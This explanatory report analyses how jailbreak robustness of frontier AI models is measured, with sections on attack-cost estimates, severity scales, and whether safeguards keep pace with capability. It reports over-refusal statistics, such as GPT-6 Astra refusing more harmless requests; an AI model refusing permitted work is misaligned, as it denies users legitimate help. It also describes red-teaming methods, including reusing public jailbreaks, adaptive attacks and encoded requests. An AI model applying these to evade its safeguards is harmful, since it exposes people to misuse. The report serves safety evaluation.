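where *c* is the average fee per attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screen, *N* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 if the successful jailbreaks have nothing distinctive in common.

Suppose each attempt costs 4 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests, and *R* is 2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 70 cents. At one success per 50 candidates, each success would cost $35, and the correction doubles this to $70. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per candidate and spend about $412 per success.

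The published estimates show a similar saving:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

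Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini on either measure, but the order of the domains depends on which measure is used. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but in this table it is the most expensive of the four domains with a finite estimate. The two measures would therefore lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to repair cyber first.

### What zero successes can establish

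Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts does not mean that none exist. Let π be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random picks include none of them is

(1 − π)^1000.

If π were 0.3%, this chance would be about 5%. Any larger share would make the result less likely, so testers can say with 95% confidence that π is at most 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is approximately 3 / *n* for *n* independent trials without a success. The 3 is rounded from −ln(0.05), or about 2.996.

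An attacker drawing from the same collection would then have to try at least 1 / 0.003, or about 333, candidates on average. Timm and colleagues put this limit into their cost formula by setting *W* to 3 and report a result of $14,200, which they interpret as the least an attacker would have to spend if a jailbreak exists.

That reading is too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost and some attackers will be lucky. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, at less than a third of the average cost. At that rate, 100 million combinations would also include about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

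The limit also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak it includes, but FAR.AI's judge misses many real successes, especially in biology. If the whole procedure detected only half of the universal jailbreaks, the upper limit on their share of candidates would double to 0.6%, and the minimum average search would fall to about 167 candidates.

The conversion to dollars gives the same $14,200 minimum for all the models, although the formula multiplies by each model's own fees. The minimum is also the same with and without the screen, which suggests that the calculation assumes nearly every candidate goes on to the full test. If almost all candidates failed the screen, an attacker would make about eight attempts on each instead of 103, and the formula would give a minimum of roughly $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be the hardest of the four to jailbreak, but the gap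 would be much smaller than the hundredfold difference FAR.AI reports.

### Testing the choices behind the cost

Any threshold for a universal jailbreak treats similar attacks differently. With 72 requests, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 70% would reach a 75% threshold about one time in five, while one with a rate of 80% would miss it about one time in nine. A model with hundreds of jailbreaks that each work on 60% of requests would be counted as having no universal jailbreaks, even though an attacker who wants one answer could use any of them.

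Timm and colleagues varied the threshold from 60% to 90% and found that the models stayed in the same order. The estimated cost fell as the threshold rose, although an attacker who wants a more reliable jailbreak should have to search longer. This happens because the formula requires only 25 attempts to confirm a success rate at the 90% threshold, compared with 142 at 60%. The dollar figure therefore depends partly on how much statistical certainty the attacker is assumed to want.

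The treatment of near-duplicates is also debatable. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two jailbreaks are by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number found in either, ignoring any that every candidate has. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks each have a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the correction is

*R* = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5,

so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as it would be for ten unrelated jailbreaks.

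That correction seems unnecessary for an attacker who draws at random from this collection. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker will find one after about 91 tries on average, however alike the ten are. Similarity matters more for an attacker with a different set of building blocks, who may lack the one that all ten rely on. It also matters to the developer, who might be able to stop all ten with one fix. The simple averages of $58 and $278 make no adjustment for similarity.

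The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching against a live model is expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations and hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The results for Grok and Gemini still hold, since adding attacks could only reveal more weaknesses. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the test leaves out the attacks most likely to succeed, and it cannot show which of the two is harder to jailbreak.

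FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, allows for this. Under the standard, developers' models should withstand readily available static attacks, using defences that competitors already run. Failing is good evidence of weak safeguards, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

Fees are a poor measure of an attacker's total effort. They exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the skill of the expert who made 77% of attacks on Grok succeed. Someone with that skill would need fewer than two candidates on average, so expertise would be the main expense. Hours of expert work would be a better measure of effort, though harder to standardise. Fees also depend on the developer's prices. If a company halved its prices, its model would appear half as expensive to jailbreak, even with identical safeguards.

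The estimate also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Screening 333 candidates on eight requests each would take almost 2,700 requests for help with weapons or hacking, and the provider could close the account long before the search ended. But a criminal may already have a suitable jailbreak from a forum and pay nothing to find it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that the figures are not market prices. They are more useful for comparing models under the same search than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend.

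The cost measure cannot detect over-refusal either. Fable 5's external safeguards blocked every plain request in the control test before the model produced an answer, but all of those requests were meant to be harmful. A buyer would need a separate test to measure how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

Cost estimates can become outdated within weeks. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June and Grok 4.5 in mid-July. The expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older version and none for the newer one, but random search found more jailbreaks overall for the newer version. FAR.AI also sent the affected companies its unredacted findings before publication, so they could start fixing the weaknesses immediately. By mid-November, Gray Swan was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Citations of the July costs should therefore include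 the model version and test date.

### One jailbreak and the withdrawal of Fable 5

FAR.AI's leaderboard would not count a jailbreak that worked only for one narrow task. In June 2026, such a jailbreak apparently led the US government to restrict one of the most capable models on the market.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version for trusted organisations. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

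According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the order reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

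Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the public evidence about the jailbreak comes largely from its own statements. But it is right that every current safeguard fails in some cases, so a rule based only on whether a jailbreak exists would block every model.

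The dispute was about what this one method added to an attacker's existing abilities, so a low average success rate would not have resolved the government's concern either. If the jailbreak had enabled people to find serious vulnerabilities that no other tool could, it would still have been worrying even if it had worked on only 1% of a thousand ordinary requests.

The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and Fable 5 returned the next day. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its finding of no universal jailbreaks applies to the strengthened version and cannot show whether the June decision was justified.

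### Rating severity

When the restriction ended, Anthropic called for a shared way of rating jailbreaks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a similar framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

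Anthropic had published an early draft of its own scale in the summer, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its first three axes closely resemble the Forum's, and it adds a fourth for how easily attackers can obtain the jailbreak:

| Axis in Anthropic's draft | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing tools | Gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
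| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

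Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so averaging the levels would be misleading. Suppose each step means five times the harm, and a model has nine jailbreaks at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4. The mean level is 1.3, but the CJS-4 jailbreak accounts for 93% of the total harm.

If Anthropic described the June jailbreak accurately, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 under the company's draft framework, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government presumably thought the capability gain was higher. The framework would have shown that both sides needed to test what other available models and tools could do with the same codebase, though it would not have settled the disagreement by itself.

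### Judgement in the score

Severity scores are less objective than they look, because somebody has to choose the axes, the weights and the score on each axis. The jailbreak bounty programme described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, giving 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, 30% to its flexibility across subjects, and 30% to how dangerous the output is.

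Under those weights, a jailbreak with the highest marks for breadth and flexibility but none for danger would score 7. One that had the highest marks for flexibility and danger but affected almost no other models would score about 6. Under Anthropic's draft, the first jailbreak would be CJS-0 if its output gave attackers nothing new. 0DIN's weights may be reasonable for rewarding researchers who find widespread problems, but are a poor basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

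The choice of reviewer also matters. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that developers often contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and set their own timetables for repairs. Gleave, a co-author, leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so he is a party to such disputes. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level gives some protection, but not if the company assigns the initial scores itself. Having several independent reviewers score the same jailbreaks would show how much the scores depend on the reviewer.

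A jailbreak's severity can also change over time, even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the vulnerability at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have received a high severity rating. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

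This moving baseline creates an awkward incentive. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can get help from it, so a jailbreak of a competitor's model adds less to what they can already do. That jailbreak then gets a lower severity score, even though the competitor's safeguards have not improved. Reviewers can make this effect visible by recording which tools and models they used as the baseline, and by reassessing old scores when a developer fixes the weakness that made the help widely available.

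## Testing whether safeguards keep pace with capability

Jailbreaking a more capable model gives an attacker more capable help, so the danger from misuse can grow even while success rates fall. Anyone who claims that safeguards are "keeping pace" needs to define the phrase so that evidence could show the claim to be false.

### Success rate times capability

Let *r* be the share of dangerous tasks on which a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, for an attacker with a stated skill, access and budget. Let *q* be the share of those tasks that the model completes when no safeguard stops it. If the two are independent, the attacker's chance of getting a dangerous task done is

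*u* = *r* × *q*.

Safeguards keep pace between two dates if *u* does not rise, which requires the success rate to fall by at least the factor by which capability grows.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, provides real figures for *q*. In late 2023, models completed under 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed 50%. The success rates below are invented:

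| | Late 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success rate (*r*) | 10% | 5% |
| Tasks completed without safeguards (*q*) | 9% | 50% |
| Product (*u*) | 0.9% | 2.5% |

A journalist could truthfully report that jailbreaks had become half as successful, even though the attacker's chance of completing a task had almost tripled. To keep that chance at 0.9%, the jailbreak success rate would have had to fall to 1.8%.

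Multiplying the two rates assumes that the jailbreak works equally often on tasks the model can complete and tasks it can't. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't make the model less capable. Without those assumptions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 9% at the first date and from 0% to 5% at the second, so the danger might have fallen. The most reliable approach is to run the jailbreak on the dangerous tasks themselves and count how many the model completes.

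OpenAI did this for one attack, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models. The company took the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections it solved none. The last two figures measure *u* directly, but only for one attack that OpenAI already knew about.

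### Tasks that were impossible before

Results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, show why the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8.

A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so if Sol already completed more than about 21% of a set of tasks, Astra's rate could not be 4.8 times as high, and the product must have fallen. Sol completed well over 21% of the tasks in CyberGym. On these figures, the safeguards more than kept pace for tasks that Sol could already do.

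The answer is different for harder tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the model finding a flaw in a widely used database system and writing a working exploit for it. When *q* starts near zero, any success rate above zero makes the product rise, so no realistic safeguard could keep pace. For newly possible tasks, setting a fixed limit on *u* makes more sense than comparing *u* with the previous model's.

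The 8.5% rate also excludes the effect of OpenAI's external filters, which would lower it. But it comes from attacks designed to beat older models, which makes Astra look better than it otherwise might.

### Old attacks flatter new models

A saved set of attacks favours newer models even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on an old model, keeps the 100 that work and runs those on a new model. The old model's success rate on the saved set is therefore 100%. Suppose also that the new model is just as vulnerable, with 100 of the original 1,000 attacks working on it, but that its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. Only about ten of the saved attacks will then work on the new model, and it will look ten times as safe as the old one.

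Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers consistently find new ones. The success rate of known attacks can therefore keep falling even if new attacks succeed as often as before.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme case. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, then ran the same fixed set on several generations. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused, without external filters:

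| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On OpenAI's broader biology test, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe prompts and Astra to 99.8%, so Sol's 10.3% is not its usual refusal rate for such requests. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are expected because the attackers were targeting those models.

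Astra's improvement is still partly real. An attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half the attacks in each set. Even if all of Astra's failures on severe biology requests were in that half, it would have refused about 96% of those attacks. The same calculation gives at least 83% for cyber. Astra is therefore unlikely to have only learned to recognise its training attacks, but it still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at its predecessors.

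OpenAI also tested jailbreaks from earlier rounds on Astra with its safeguards in place. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. New searches found jailbreaks that a test using only the old attacks would have missed. These got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

Counts of known jailbreaks need the same caution. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The decline suggests that Anthropic got much better at stopping familiar attacks, but the suspension of Fable 5 in June cut the testing short, and Hall describes 11 as a minimum.

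### New attacks break the time series

Updating the attacks avoids these problems but makes it unclear whether a change comes from the model or from the attacks. An invented example with two models and two sets of attacks shows the difficulty:

| Success rate | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 attacks | 40% | 5% |
| 2026 attacks | 60% | 30% |

The success rate of the 2025 attacks falls from 40% on the 2025 model to 5% on the 2026 model, an eightfold reduction. The success rate of the 2026 attacks only halves, from 60% to 30%. A tester who tested each model only with attacks from its own year would report a fall from 40% to 30%.

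The last comparison is the most relevant to whether safeguards are keeping pace, because attackers get new methods as developers release new models. It is valid only if the testers were equally skilled and made the same effort in both years. If they had twice as long in 2026, some of the 30% would reflect the extra time. Running both sets of attacks on both models separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of the model, but the old model must still be available. The judge and the set of requests must also stay the same, and OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change enough that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

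Using a fixed attacker model does not solve the problem either. Suppose success depends on the gap between the attacker's ability and the target's, so that each one-unit improvement in the attacker adds 1 to the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). If the success rate is 20%, an attacker that improves by two units will reach about 65% against the same target. If the target also improves by two units, the rate returns to 20%. A tester who kept the old attacker would see the rate fall to about 3% and might credit the safeguards, although real attackers could switch to the better model. Changing the attacker creates the opposite problem, as in AI4I's finding that Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5.

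### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its testers adapt their methods to each system, so a developer can't do well just by blocking last year's attacks. By late 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

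The institute looked for jailbreaks that got answers to biological misuse requests from two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one for the first system took ten minutes of expert time, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The widely repeated "40-fold" improvement comes from this comparison.

The 40-fold rise in the hours experts needed to find a universal jailbreak comes from comparing two systems, so it does not show how fast safeguards improve in general. It also cannot be compared directly with the fivefold rise in completed cyber tasks, because an expert who finds a universal jailbreak once can use it on many requests. Someone willing to spend an hour would probably have broken the first system but not the second, while someone willing to spend two days might well have broken both. The safeguards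 may therefore have kept pace against casual attackers but not against determined ones. The institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

The gains were also concentrated in biological misuse, where several companies had added filters and worked to fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The UK AI Security Institute often found other kinds of request much easier to jailbreak, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says that jailbreaking a model for less protected requests takes about ten minutes. Breaking the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

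The institute's later results mostly concern cybersecurity. In 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. Finding it took six hours, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected more testing to find similar attacks. FAR.AI's earlier search with static attacks had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two results together show that tests without adaptive attackers can miss universal jailbreaks.

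These times do not show whether cyber safeguards improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI let the institute's testers read its monitoring model's reasoning and the exact policy wording. Ordinary attackers can't see either, so they would probably have needed longer. But in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such methods spread, hours of expert work will become a less complete measure of what an attack requires.

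Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If developers choose which models outsiders can test, the trend in test results may not represent all their releases.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and open-weight models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has much weaker protection than the best closed systems the institute tested. In May 2026, each of FAR.AI's three jailbreaks succeeded against it 98–100% of the time. *Security Stress Test* reports that the three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of the attacker's time. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which succeeded against V4-Pro 100% of the time without any changes.

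The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. When *r* is close to 100%, *u* is almost equal to *q*, so attackers benefit from nearly every improvement in capability.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears much harder to jailbreak when tested with older attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested it with two established types of automated jailbreak from JailbreakBench, and it scored 93.5 out of 100, while three other models scored between 99.5 and 100. FAR.AI's attackers needed only 15 minutes and a public prompt to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a buyer who saw only Ubicloud's scores might think it was nearly as hard to jailbreak as the other three.

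More than a year earlier, in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and every one worked, as Fortune (2025) reported. The two tests used different prompts, and a decline in safeguards is hard to detect when success rates are already near 100%. But the results show that DeepSeek's later model still lacked effective protection against simple attacks.

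FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could add filters. DeepSeek cannot fix copies of its models that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. The UK AI Security Institute therefore reports more limited progress on safeguards for open-weight models.

Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the harmful skill, which would lower *q* rather than *r*. In October 2026, the institute found that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Filtering may also be harder to apply to general cybersecurity knowledge, because defenders need much of the same material as attackers.

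### What refusal training and filters each achieve

OpenAI strengthened different safeguards in its last two flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. In tests without external filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Its main improvements were in the filters, including new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. For Astra, OpenAI kept that filter design and put more work into training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. Testing only the bare models or only the filters would have missed most of the improvement in one of the two releases.

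For GPT-5.6, the filters detected 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test. If they caught the same share of successful cyber jailbreaks, they would reduce the 41% that got past Sol's refusal training to

0.41 × (1 − 0.806) ≈ 8%.

That is close to the 8.5% that got past Astra's refusal training with no filter. The calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which is optimistic, because an attacker will look for prompts that get past both. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make shared failures less likely, but the institute's universal jailbreaks show that an attack can still defeat the whole system.

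Anthropic trained its filters on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version did about as well on synthetic tests and increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The best results against human attackers and the low over-refusal therefore came from different versions.

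The first generation of filters reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security company. A cut of that size could offset a nearly 20-fold rise in capability, if it held for the attacks that matter. But participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic.

The second generation of filters took much less computing power to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a test on real traffic in which the new filters could not block anything. They flagged about 500 requests per million, some perhaps correctly. The older filters would have caused about 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests. The paper also reports more than 1,700 hours of human attacks, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently extracted highly detailed answers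 to all the target questions about weapons.

NeuralTrust lists the new system's result, "0.005 per 1,000 queries", in the same row as the 86% and 4.4% success rates. That figure appears to be the number of weaknesses found per thousand queries during the human attacks, so it is not a success rate. Treating it as one would make the new filters seem thousands of times as effective as the old ones.

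Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is good evidence of robustness, but only against those attackers and under that demanding definition of "universal". Attackers differ in skill and learn from one another, so discoveries don't come at a constant rate. If they did, this result would imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least 567 hours per discovery. Anthropic acknowledges that US and UK government testers found a range of weaknesses in earlier versions of the classifiers, both before and after release.

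Fable 5's cybersecurity filters leave a wider safety margin than those on earlier models, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, but a well-known jailbreaker soon claimed to have beaten the filters, HEAL Security reports. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the published material did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The dispute was partly about what counts as success, because Anthropic counts an attack only if it bypasses the core safeguards and produces meaningful help.

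Stronger protection has also increased over-refusal at OpenAI. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the company's models with their safeguards on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures across a wider range of topics. Biology seems to be an exception, since OpenAI's biology test also found slightly more over-refusal. Anyone checking whether safeguards keep pace should therefore hold over-refusal constant or report it too.

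### Does capability bring robustness?

More capable models might resist jailbreaks better without any special effort from developers, because they are better at recognizing what an attacker is trying to do. To test this, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so a linear fit on capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

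An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a weak correlation, about 0.31 in size. With 20 models, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.31 would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, so a moderately strong relationship would still be possible. The comparison is also between models rather than over time, so it cannot show whether one developer's safeguards improve as fast as its models do.

OpenAI's fixed attack set allows a rough comparison of its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but refused about the same share of cyber and severe biology attacks. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model of its generation, refused far more than either. Changes in safety training explain these results better than capability does. However, the attacks were aimed at the older models, and OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high scores reflect a general tendency to refuse.

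Among the GPT-6 models, Astra did best in every category in the table above, so capability may make models more robust when developers apply similar training to models of different sizes. This pattern holds less well for cyber, where Luna refused more attacks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into building and testing their defences.

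Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands a language or code that its filter doesn't, a user can use it to make harmful requests that the filter misses. Capable models are also useful for finding jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and it reports that newer attacker models find more with the same amount of computing. Developers can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before release, but attackers may eventually have equally good tools.

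### Falling behind, catching up or diverging

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Computer Weekly described the rise from minutes to hours in the institute's tests as a significant improvement. BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, covered the same findings under the headline *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

The argument that safeguards are falling behind is that a successful jailbreak can now do more harm. Experts have kept finding universal jailbreaks, the best of which barely reduce the model's abilities, and models can now do damage that they couldn't a year ago. The argument is strongest for skilled attackers and for open-weight models. It is weaker for novices, who may be unable to find a new jailbreak for the best-defended products but can still copy a published one.

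Some evidence suggests that safeguards are catching up. Experts need more hours to find jailbreaks, over-refusal fell between Anthropic's two generations of filters, and Astra resisted attackers not used in its training. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, even with feedback that ordinary users don't get. But much of this evidence comes from developers, and the clearest gains found by independent testers are in biology. In cybersecurity, the institute was still finding universal jailbreaks within hours in 2026.

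Divergence in protection fits more of the evidence than either of these possibilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Protection also differs between biological and other harms, and between closed and open-weight models.

If attackers can choose among models, the best option available to them matters more than the average. For a given task, it is

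*u*\* = max over all available models of (*r* × *q*).

Suppose a closed model completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks and its safeguards fail 5% of the time, so *u* is 2.5%. An open-weight model completes 35% of the tasks, but its safeguards always fail, so *u* is 35%. Improving the closed model's safeguards would not reduce *u*\*.

Strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can make practical use of an ability. The length of the delay depends partly on how quickly models with weak safeguards catch up. The institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks through most of 2025. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap was only four to seven months.

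## Checking what conclusions an average supports

If one model has an average success rate of 3% and another has 9%, and the tester counted correctly, the first model's rate is indisputably lower. The claim that the first model is safer needs several further premises, and the average is not evidence for any of them. The same is true of claims about defences, AI models in general and whether safeguards are falling behind.

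### The premises behind four common claims

Two average success rates can show that one model is safer than another only if they estimate the same quantity. The judge must make similar errors on both models, the tester must run both in the form people use, and the difference between the rates must be too large to be due to chance. The model with the lower average must also have the lower rate for the attacks and harms that matter to the reader.

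Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely measure a judge's accuracy separately for each target, so they rarely check whether its errors are similar across targets. AI4I read some of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 by hand and found that about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would miss many of these and make Fable 5.1 look safer than a model that complies openly.

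The ranking of the models also often changes with the type of attack. In Conley and Chang's test of 15 closed models, the single-turn and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models, with the single-turn rate higher for some and the multi-turn rate higher for others. Calling one of these models "safer" therefore means little without specifying whether the attacks are single messages or long conversations.

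To show that a defence reduced risk, a test must change only the defence and give it no information it would lack in real use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two protocols that differ on the second condition. Under one, a defence facing an encoded request could also read the original, unencoded version. Under the other, it could read only what the attacker sent, as in a real deployment. The measured benefit depended strongly on the protocol in all seven cases compared.

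A test of a defence should also give attackers a chance to respond to it. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 40% to 4%, but people who revise their prompts can get back to 30%. The filter has cut the success rate tenfold for the fixed set, but only by a quarter for people who adapt. Even a defence that withstands adaptation may not reduce total risk if it refuses many harmless requests from defenders, or if the attackers it stops get the same help elsewhere, which tests of a single model cannot detect.

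"Current models are unsafe" can be much easier to support than "current models are safe". One reproducible failure proves that a safeguard can fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism. A low average can't prove that a safeguard never fails, because the tester may have missed an attack that works. Someone who calls models safe also has to say which models, which harms and what rate is acceptable.

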